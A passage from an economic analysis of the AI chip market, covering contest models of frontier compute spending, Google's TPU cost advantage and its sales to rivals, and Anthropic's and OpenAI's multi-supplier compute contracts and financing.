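It is also harsh in assuming that the newcomer's budget is fixed. A newcomer whose budget doubles every year loses ground more slowly. In the first case, the price cut would keep it at the frontier for about six months longer if training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and about 19 months longer if they grow 2.4-fold. A developer that can already increase its budget as fast as training costs grow would benefit from the price cut indefinitely.

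### Where the argument could fail

The growth in spending has to end eventually. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years, and Korinek and Vipra observe that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. There are already signs of strain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that investment by the five largest hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026.

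The limit would widen the frontier if it were the same for everyone. In the contest above, capping each developer's compute spending at $10 billion lets seven enter instead of five, because the leaders can no longer outspend the rest. But lenders don't apply the same limit to everyone. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced almost $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data center program, which the company announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Hutcheson concluded that financing is unlikely to constrain frontier developers soon.

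Suppliers' credit largely made that possible. Investors lent $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the covered debt pays 5.75% interest and the uncovered part 8.5%, though the uncovered lenders also wait longer to be repaid. So competition among chip suppliers can raise frontier spending even if chip prices don't change, because a supplier that wants an order can back the buyer's debt with its own credit. An unknown lab is unlikely to get such terms and would probably be the first to run short if capital became scarce.

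Diminishing returns would be a more serious problem for the argument. Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in late 2024, while training compute has multiplied. If a developer's income grew in step with those points, a model's value would grow with the logarithm of compute, A·ln C. The most profitable amount to spend on compute would then be A, whatever chips cost, so cheaper chips would not change the cost of the frontier. If value had a ceiling, spending would eventually fall as chips got cheaper, and newcomers would catch up.

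For spending to respond as strongly as it does at β = 0.5, each fivefold increase in compute must make a model about 2.2 times as valuable. Recent sales make that believable. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But that growth also reflects new products and customers who were slow to adopt older models, so we can't infer β from it. It is relevant to the question Korinek and Vipra left open, because the prize currently seems to be growing faster than the cost of training. Under the contest formula, that leaves room for more developers if the growth is not confined to the current leaders.

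Better algorithms can change training costs far more than chip prices do. Du finds no significant difference between regions in the price of compute, and attributes a 63-fold gap in training costs to model design, mainly designs that use only part of the model for each token. At the recent rate, chips would take more than ten years to improve that much. The gap may be overstated, since published training costs often leave out experiments, which Cottier and colleagues estimate bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. But even a fraction of the gap would matter more to a newcomer than any cut in Nvidia's prices that competition from AMD or Google could cause.

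In both calculations, a better algorithm that everyone has works like a cheaper chip, and the leaders spend the saving on larger training runs. But an algorithm that only the newcomer has can substitute for a great deal of money for a while. Korinek and Vipra think the leaders now tend to have this advantage instead. Leading developers published their model designs quite freely until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and have since become much more secretive, and their best internal models help them develop the next ones.

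## The case that the gains go to cloud companies with their own chips

Google and Amazon design two of the strongest rivals to Nvidia's chips and are also two of Nvidia's largest customers. They get their own chips at cost but charge other developers a market price for them, and they train models that compete with those developers' models. On this view, a more competitive chip market mostly moves profit from Nvidia to the cloud companies, and a developer without its own chips replaces one powerful supplier with another.

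### Cost price and market price

The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated the size of the difference. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) compared the total cost of ownership, meaning the cost of the hardware plus housing and running it, of Google's seventh-generation TPU and Nvidia's GB200, the version of Blackwell sold in racks of 72. Google's cost per chip was about 44% lower than the GB200's. An outside customer renting the same TPU pays up to 30% less than the GB200's cost. So if a GB200 costs 100, a TPU costs Google about 56 and the customer at least 70, which is a quarter more than Google pays.

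The TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google's real advantage over a buyer of Nvidia chips is closer to 38%. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind these estimates to investors, and outsiders can't check it. Patel and colleagues think the 30% discount reflects what Anthropic pays, so a smaller customer probably pays more.

The gap is wide partly because Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches and cables around the chip.

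Only very large users can copy Google, as The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* also argues. If a chip and its software cost an illustrative $1 billion to develop and each chip saves $18,000, the project breaks even at about 56,000 chips. The $18,000 is the low end of the gap between what Google pays for a TPU and what a B200 sells for. A startup that needs 5,000 chips would spend $200,000 per chip on development.

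The cost of developing a chip also recurs with every generation, and generations are getting shorter. Google has gone from one TPU every two years to two in a single year, according to Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*.

Developing a first AI chip also takes about three years. Google realized in 2013 that AI would force it to double its number of data centers, and its first TPUs went into production in 2016. If the cost of frontier training keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will be about 43 times as high by the time a developer that starts designing a chip today can use it.

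Google also designs the chip, the network and much of the data center together. Patel and colleagues argue that this let systems built from earlier TPUs match systems built from Nvidia's chips, even though the TPUs themselves were weaker on paper. In late 2025, Google's best TPU software tools were still available only inside the company. Anthropic could manage without them because it had hired people who had worked on TPU software at Google.

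Finally, the owner of a chip decides who gets it. When every cloud has a waiting list, this may matter more than the price.

### Unequal costs in the contest

Let two developers compete for a prize V, each winning in proportion to its compute, as in the contest between equals. This time a unit of compute costs the first developer c₁ and the second c₂. If they buy q₁ and q₂ units, the first expects V·q₁/(q₁+q₂) − c₁q₁. It stops buying when one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, and so does the second:

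V·q₂/(q₁+q₂)² = c₁

V·q₁/(q₁+q₂)² = c₂

Dividing the second equation by the first gives q₁/q₂ = c₂/c₁, so the first developer holds c₂/(c₁+c₂) of the compute. With a 40% cost advantage (c₁ = 0.6, c₂ = 1), its share is 62.5%.

Both developers spend the same amount on compute, about 23% of the prize, but the first gets more compute for it. Each makes a profit of V times the square of its share of the compute, which is 39% of the prize for the first and 14% for the second. A 5-to-3 lead in compute therefore becomes a lead of nearly 3 to 1 in profit.

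The advantage also reduces the number of developers, even though nobody's costs go up. With a prize of $100 billion and an entry cost of $4 billion, there was room for five equal developers. If one of them gets the 40% advantage and *k* others pay the full price, each of the others holds 0.6/(0.6 + *k*) of the compute. With three others, each has a sixth of the compute and keeps $2.8 billion, too little to cover the entry cost. With two, each keeps $5.3 billion and stays, so the field falls from five developers to three.

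### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It works out how many chips each designer delivered, mainly from company revenue, then divides them among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. It puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 at 21%, Meta's at about 13%, and Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, and attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns it.

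Google is far ahead of the other hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of those (90% confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia.

These figures are medians from a simulation, and some of the inputs are based on little evidence. For example, the figure for Oracle's purchases before 2025 comes from a single analyst's estimate. The count also excludes smuggled chips and the custom chips of Microsoft and Meta.

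Even if the rise to 71% is accurate, custom chips explain only part of it. The same five companies still own about 64% of the compute that remains when TPUs are excluded. Most of the concentration comes from rich companies buying large numbers of Nvidia chips.

Cloud companies also don't use all the compute they own to train their own models. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside customers and businesses that use Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, uses slightly less than half of the company's total. Allowing for the time it takes to install new chips, that would have given DeepMind a little under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and owned almost none of them. So although Google had a quarter of the world's compute, DeepMind may have been no better supplied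 than OpenAI, its main rival.

The ownership series ends there, but TPU output has kept rising. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's figure and about half the TPU compute Google owned at the start of the year. Analysts at Fubon expect Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, TechSpot reports, while Nvidia might ship 12.4 million data center GPUs in that year. But a growing number of the new TPUs belong to other owners, and Epoch AI plans to revisit its rule of counting them all as Google's.

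### Custom chips on general sale

Google now sells TPUs to companies that compete with it. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google sold about $1.2 billion of complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026 and had orders worth more than $150 billion. Anthropic is the largest buyer, and Meta has agreed to rent hundreds of thousands of TPUs together with it.

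Oracle announced in October that it will rent out both versions of the eighth-generation TPU from 2027. It will be the first major cloud other than Google's to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Oracle is reportedly buying the chips itself, for large customers it shares with Google. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs.

To sell its chips to others, Google also needed companies willing to host them. Nvidia has invested in many of the smaller clouds, including CoreWeave and Lambda, and Patel and colleagues say this gives those clouds a strong incentive not to install anyone else's accelerators. Google turned instead to the cloud company Fluidstack and to cryptocurrency miners, who already had sites with large power connections.

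Lenders were wary of these deals because a data center lease runs for 15 years or more, while a set of accelerators earns money for only four or five. So Google promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack couldn't. Such promises covered up to $44 billion of leases by July 2026, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026).

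Outside customers seem to get a good part of the savings. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, measured how cheaply seventh-generation TPUs run open-weight models on long, multi-step tasks at the prices outsiders pay. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X, over a wide range of speeds. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper at 4-bit precision, though the lower precision makes the model less accurate. The tests covered only inference, so they are weak evidence of whether outsiders also save when they train on TPUs.

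The contest may help explain why Google would sell a cheap chip to a rival. Suppose Google competes with one other developer for a prize of $100 billion, and compute costs Google 56 a unit. For simplicity, suppose also that all the chips are equally fast and that Google can get as many TPUs as it wants.

| Where the rival gets compute | Rival's cost per unit | Google's share of compute | Google keeps | Rival keeps |
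|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips at the market price | 100 | 64% | $41 billion | $13 billion |
| TPUs rented from Google | 70 | 56% | $36 billion, including $5 billion from the rental | $20 billion |
| Equally cheap chips from another cloud company | 70 | 56% | $31 billion | $20 billion |

If Nvidia were the only alternative, Google would do best to keep its TPUs to itself. Once Amazon offers the rival something similar, refusing to sell loses Google $5 billion without slowing the rival down. A company with a cheap chip therefore has more reason to sell it when one or two others have one too. Amazon's plan to sell Trainium directly from late 2027 matters even to developers who never buy it, because it gives Google more reason to sell them TPUs.

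Threatening to switch to other chips can also save money, at least for a very large customer. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% before it had deployed any TPUs, because Nvidia chose to invest in OpenAI rather than lower its prices. Nvidia is unlikely to do the same for a developer that rents a few thousand GPUs.

### Did Google sell too much?

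In November 2025 Google had arguably the best model in the world, Gemini 3 Pro, which it had trained entirely on TPUs. By August 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth. They blame this partly on Google's decision to sell huge amounts of compute to Gemini's strongest competitors on long contracts, with no way to take it back. They estimate that Anthropic is buying more than 20% of all TPUs shipping from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027, not counting the hundreds of thousands it rents.

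In a July SemiAnalysis article, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) wrote that a long-term sale of compute "with no clawback" could be a death sentence for Meta's own lab.

This account has some independent support. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* relayed a Bloomberg report in June that Google's researchers had to queue for TPUs. Google didn't dispute the report and replied that every developer was short of compute.

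Google has also been renting GPUs from SpaceX, which owns the data centers of Elon Musk's xAI, on a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. *Meta Compute* (Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns about four times as much per megawatt from this deal as other clouds charge. Google may have wanted those GPUs for its cloud customers rather than for Gemini. Either way, it was selling compute on long contracts while paying a very high price for more.

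It is hard to tell how much the sales hurt Gemini. Kan and colleagues also describe Google as slow and cautious, and say it had lost many of its best reinforcement learning researchers. Either problem could have caused the same decline. They put the odds of Google's returning to the frontier at basically zero, but Gemini 4 is now one of the strongest public models, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

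The episode does weaken one assumption in the case, that a company with cheap chips gives its own lab the benefit. In the contest, a TPU costs Google only the 56 it pays for it. But if customers would rent every TPU that Google can install, each one that DeepMind uses also costs Google the 14 it would have earned from a tenant. The total is then 70, the same as the tenant pays. A company that counts those lost earnings when it allocates compute gives its lab no cost advantage.

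Google seems to be moving in that direction because of the money. Kan and colleagues estimate Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027, they expect Google's cloud to earn $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work and another $120 billion from TPU sales. The cloud's operating income has already tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. So the gains do go to the cloud company, but mostly as profit from selling chips and renting out compute, and much of the compute goes to its rivals.

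### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, but so far this has helped them much less. Both produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, and both still rely mainly on Nvidia. Microsoft is Nvidia's largest customer. It could rent out its Maia chips, but most cloud customers still want Nvidia's. Microsoft got its access to the frontier through its deal with OpenAI rather than through its own chips.

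Meta has no cloud business, so it has to justify the whole cost of its MTIA chips by its own needs. To reach the necessary volume, it agreed with Broadcom in April 2026 to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA chips from several generations by the end of 2028. Deliveries of the first gigawatt will start in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call, Broadcom described a similar agreement with OpenAI, which also has no cloud business but needs gigawatts of compute. A very large developer can therefore have the scale to justify a custom chip without being a cloud company.

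Meta also shows that a company with enough money can get a lot of AI compute without a good chip of its own. SemiAnalysis expected Meta to have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although much of that runs advertising and recommendation systems. Meta pays for this compute with advertising revenue, and gets much of it by leasing data centers and renting capacity from cloud companies.

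If its lab can't use the compute, Meta could rent it out. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that short, cancellable rentals like SpaceX's could earn Meta about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Both companies rely mainly on Nvidia's accelerators, so when compute is this scarce, its owner can charge high prices no matter who designed the chips.

### Prices, terms and delivery dates

To know how much custom chips favor their owners, we would need to compare what outside customers get with what the owners' own teams get. On price, the estimates of 70 and 56 suggest a markup of about a quarter, which is noticeable but much smaller than the margin Nvidia earns. If the markup grew as TPUs became better established, Google would become the kind of supplier its customers were trying to escape.

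Contract terms may matter more than price. A developer with a long contract that the chip owner can't cancel is fairly safe, even if the owner is a direct competitor, while a developer on a 90-day contract can lose its compute in the middle of a training run. Anthropic has this protection in its long contracts with Google. After the complaints about Gemini, Google may well ask for a way to take compute back in the next round of contracts, which would be good evidence that the gains go to the chip owners.

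Delivery dates are the hardest to compare. Broadcom began production shipments of the eighth-generation TPU for inference in the summer of 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Oracle's customers will get it in 2027. A delay of several months is normal for a new cloud service, but compute per frontier training run grows about fivefold a year, so it more than doubles during a six-month delay. Nobody outside Google knows when DeepMind gets a new chip relative to the largest tenants, or how much longer smaller customers wait.

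Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle, which buy compute by the gigawatt. Google needs customers like these to pay for its chips. A developer that wants ten thousand TPUs has much less to bargain with, and may gain little from being able to choose between Nvidia and Google.

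## How Anthropic trains on several kinds of chip, and what it costs

Anthropic is the largest outside user of both Google's and Amazon's accelerators. It reached the frontier while owning almost none of the chips it trained on, so it is the main test of whether a varied chip market can keep an independent developer at the frontier. It is also easier to study than its rivals because it had to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with US regulators before going public in November 2026. The filing and its amendments show what Anthropic pays for compute and on what terms.

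### The deals, from Amazon to AMD

Anthropic has worked with Amazon since 2023. Together they launched Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centers, and by April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. It had used Google's TPUs for several years when it agreed in October 2025 to take up to a million of them. That deal was worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

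Anthropic also used Nvidia GPUs, but had no close relationship with Nvidia until the following month, when it announced a technology partnership with the company. In the same announcement, it committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run Claude on Nvidia chips (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025).

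Anthropic then signed two larger deals for custom chips in April 2026. One, with Google and Broadcom, was for several gigawatts of the next TPU generation, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The other was with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, in which Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years. Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 was due by the end of 2026.

Most of this capacity had not yet arrived when Anthropic ran short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in December 2025 that it planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was lower than expected. Demand for its coding and office tools then surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. From May it rented Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which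 could supply them quickly.

Anthropic paid heavily for the speed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the first rental at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, a data center that size costs about $11 billion to build, and Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use one. It paid this scarcity price even though it had three other suppliers. By October it had signed further SpaceX deals, worth up to $120.5 billion in all.

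The AMD deal came in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that deliveries of AMD's MI450 GPUs will start in the first half of 2027. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, the software that developers need to run models on its GPUs.

### Which chips train Claude

Anthropic says that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that it assigns each job to the chip that suits it best. It calls Amazon its primary training partner, so Trainium probably has the largest role in training.

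Little else is certain. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro entirely on TPUs, but Anthropic's announcements of these deals don't link any particular Claude model to the chips that trained it. "Training" can mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or the many smaller experiments that precede both, so a developer could do all its pretraining on Trainium and still truthfully say that it trains on three kinds of chip. Anthropic also doesn't claim in these announcements to have split a single pretraining run across two kinds of chip.

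AMD's role is even less certain. Anthropic lists AMD GPUs among the chips its software can assign work to, but the large deliveries haven't started. That software took years to build, which adds to the cost of using several kinds of chip.

Having several kinds of chip can help training even if some of them only serve customers, because serving requests on GPUs at SpaceX frees Trainium capacity for research.

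### Compute costs against revenue

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In 2025 its compute had cost 160% of its revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance.

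The trend reversed a little in the third quarter. Compute costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion while revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, so compute costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third for serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If nearly all the rest was for research, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in six months on compute that brought in no direct revenue. A newcomer without customers would have to raise similar sums from investors, and Anthropic's bill has grown since.

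### What the commitments add up to

The table shows the main commitments, using the November 2 amendment where it updated the original filing. Some may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum, owed even if Anthropic uses less |
| Amazon | Mainly Trainium | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum, owed even if Anthropic uses less |
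| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Minimum, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Chip lessors | Chips for Anthropic's own data centers | $125.2 billion | Five-year leases | Rent, before interest |
| Google and others | More TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Estimate that depends on delivery and price |
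| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 gigawatts | From the first half of 2027 | Purchase |

Anthropic left the total blank in its first filing, so reporters calculated their own. Forlini's figure of $542 billion to $567 billion adds $417 billion in contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 to the estimate for TPUs from 2028 to 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion at that point, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

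Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Actual purchases could fall below $475 billion, because that figure includes all $120.5 billion of the SpaceX deals, which either side can end early.

Downing's headline and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) both put the total at about $800 billion. That is probably roughly the sum of three figures in the filing: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on June 30, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and about $245 billion of obligations added later. These add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

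Anthropic has since reported its own total in its November 10 amendment, which lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The previous total did not include the 2028 to 2031 TPU estimate. If the new one doesn't either, adding the estimate would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

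Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and the company has other costs. But it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public.

### What Anthropic gained from several suppliers

The clearest gain was getting capacity at different dates. SpaceX could provide GPUs in 2026, Microsoft's contract started in November, and AMD's racks and the next TPUs arrive in 2027. No single supplier could easily have provided all of this. Google's own researchers were queuing for TPUs in June, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic's mix of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller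 lab has, but cautions that contracted capacity may not have power or permits yet.

Suppliers also competed to finance Anthropic. Google bought $10 billion of its shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion the next month and offered up to $15 billion more. These stakes give the suppliers little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners. Their agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although each investor can waive its own cap.

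OpenAI accepted much harsher terms than Anthropic in its January 2023 deal, which kept Microsoft as its only cloud provider and promised Microsoft most of OpenAI's early profits. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them has that kind of exclusivity. This difference is probably the best evidence that having several suppliers gave Anthropic bargaining power.

Anthropic has since given up some of that power. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over their terms, and its total compute spending in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of $39 billion. If it stopped growing, it could move very little of its work to a cheaper chip. It can now choose suppliers mostly for the compute it adds, but it has grown fast enough that this choice is still valuable.

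AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and doesn't mark any other buyer's contracts that way. But OpenAI has no public filing, so its contracts may be just as strict.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic its compute, own some of its shares, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. Anthropic can end a company's contract if the company seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, but ending the contract would not supply the missing chips.

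A cloud company that withheld chips from Anthropic would reduce its own income. The suppliers own shares in Anthropic, collect its minimum payments, and earn money from customers who run Claude on their clouds. Amazon alone has more than 100,000 such customers. The conflict of interest is more likely to show up as late delivery than as a refusal to supply chips, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

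SpaceX is the more worrying supplier because it owns xAI, a direct competitor, and has no long commitment to Anthropic. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026, after which the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's total compute bill averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, including some SpaceX rent. After the guaranteed periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can take the GPUs back on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can also leave, which would help if cheaper capacity is available by then.

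The suppliers' financing has conditions too. Google can defer the money it has tied to revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has always exceeded. Amazon will release another $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. So Google's money is least certain when sales disappoint, which is when Anthropic would most need it, and Amazon's arrives as Anthropic takes on more Amazon compute.

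### Leased data centers of its own

Anthropic plans to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct. In an ordinary cloud contract, one company provides the building, the power and the chips. Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the site, secure the power and run the building, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. The first of these data centers opened in 2026, and Anthropic names the cloud company Fluidstack as one of the partners that develop and operate them.

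The main advantage is that Anthropic can commit to a building early and choose the chips later, typically 12 to 18 months before it needs them. It can then take whichever chips are best or cheapest at that point, which keeps suppliers competing for longer. This approach also needs little cash at the start. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

The risk is a long commitment to power. Some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years, and Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, with no cap on fuel costs. The chip leases from Broadcom last five years, so a power contract may outlast several generations of chips.

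Anthropic provides little of the money for the chips in its first big lease. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy racks of TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Anthropic's rent repays them. Broadcom guarantees the debt up to a reported limit of $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold before it has to pay the lenders. Epoch AI traced five data centers where Fluidstack will house Anthropic's chips, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of capacity and $15.2 billion of debt. Google partly guarantees Fluidstack's rent there.

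*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic borrow from Broadcom the rent on equipment it leases from the company. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of that rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt.

Anthropic Direct gives Anthropic more say over its data centers and the timing of its chip purchases, but Anthropic still relies on Google's and Broadcom's credit, and the first large lease is for Google's chips. Anthropic expects the plan to account for a growing share of its compute spending. If Anthropic's own credit becomes good enough to borrow without these guarantees, the plan could make it much more independent.

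### Has diverse supply created a new frontier developer?

Anthropic's models are still among the strongest available, which shows that a developer with no cloud business or chip of its own can stay at the frontier using other companies' chips, even those of its rivals. It is less clear that a diverse supply of chips got Anthropic there. OpenAI reached the frontier on Nvidia GPUs rented from Microsoft, and xAI did so with Nvidia GPUs and Elon Musk's backing, so a developer can get there with one good chip and enough money.

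The best argument that diverse supply helped create Anthropic is that Google and Amazon, which each had a chip to promote, both began financing it in 2023 and 2024, when it was much smaller. Their rivalry gave it two sources of money and compute. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by the time of its large TPU deal in October 2025, so the later contracts expanded a company that was already a leading developer.

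A newcomer would find this hard to repeat. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic hold about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI compute, and the third-largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. The count uses the face value of contracts, including the maximum for capped deals, and leaves out compute that companies build for themselves, so it overstates the two developers' share of all compute. It still gives a good idea of who can sign contracts this large. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

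Even so, Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion. Customers now pay for its compute, and its cash makes suppliers and lenders willing to sign contracts with it. A startup would need a large cash reserve before it had customers to pay for its compute.

Some chip suppliers, most obviously AMD, still need to prove themselves, as Google and Amazon did in 2023. AMD has financed small developers and clouds, but independent developers such as Zyphra have so far trained only models well below the frontier on its chips, and its multi-gigawatt deals this year have been with Meta and Anthropic. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of further deployments through 2028 the same way Anthropic's TPU lease was financed. The developers they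 have named as customers are Anthropic and OpenAI.

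## How OpenAI moved from one chip supplier to many

OpenAI reached the frontier on Nvidia GPUs rented from Microsoft. It signed its first large deals for other chips only in 2025, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. These deals therefore show what competition among chip sellers does for a buyer that is already very large.

### More clouds, mostly the same chip

In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud provider but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It dropped that right in October, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By then OpenAI had also signed contracts with Oracle, Google Cloud and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, but it mainly rented Nvidia GPUs from them. Amazon's first contract with OpenAI, worth $38 billion over seven years from November 2025, was also for Nvidia GPUs.

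Google was a partial exception. According to Parekh, OpenAI became a TPU customer in June 2025, though OpenAI said then that it was only testing the chips and had no plans to use them at scale.

The chip deals came in a burst. In three weeks, from September 22 to October 13, 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 26 gigawatts of accelerators:

- Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts and said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as the systems came into use. A letter of intent is not a contract, and Nvidia warned investors in November that there might never be a final agreement.
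- AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of GPUs, but OpenAI made a binding commitment only for the first.
- Broadcom agreed to help build 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design. Converge Digest reported that the rollout would run from the second half of 2026 through 2029, at an undisclosed price.

OpenAI says it had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, so the 26 gigawatts it had announced were nearly 14 times its existing capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 26 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion.

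### Inference first

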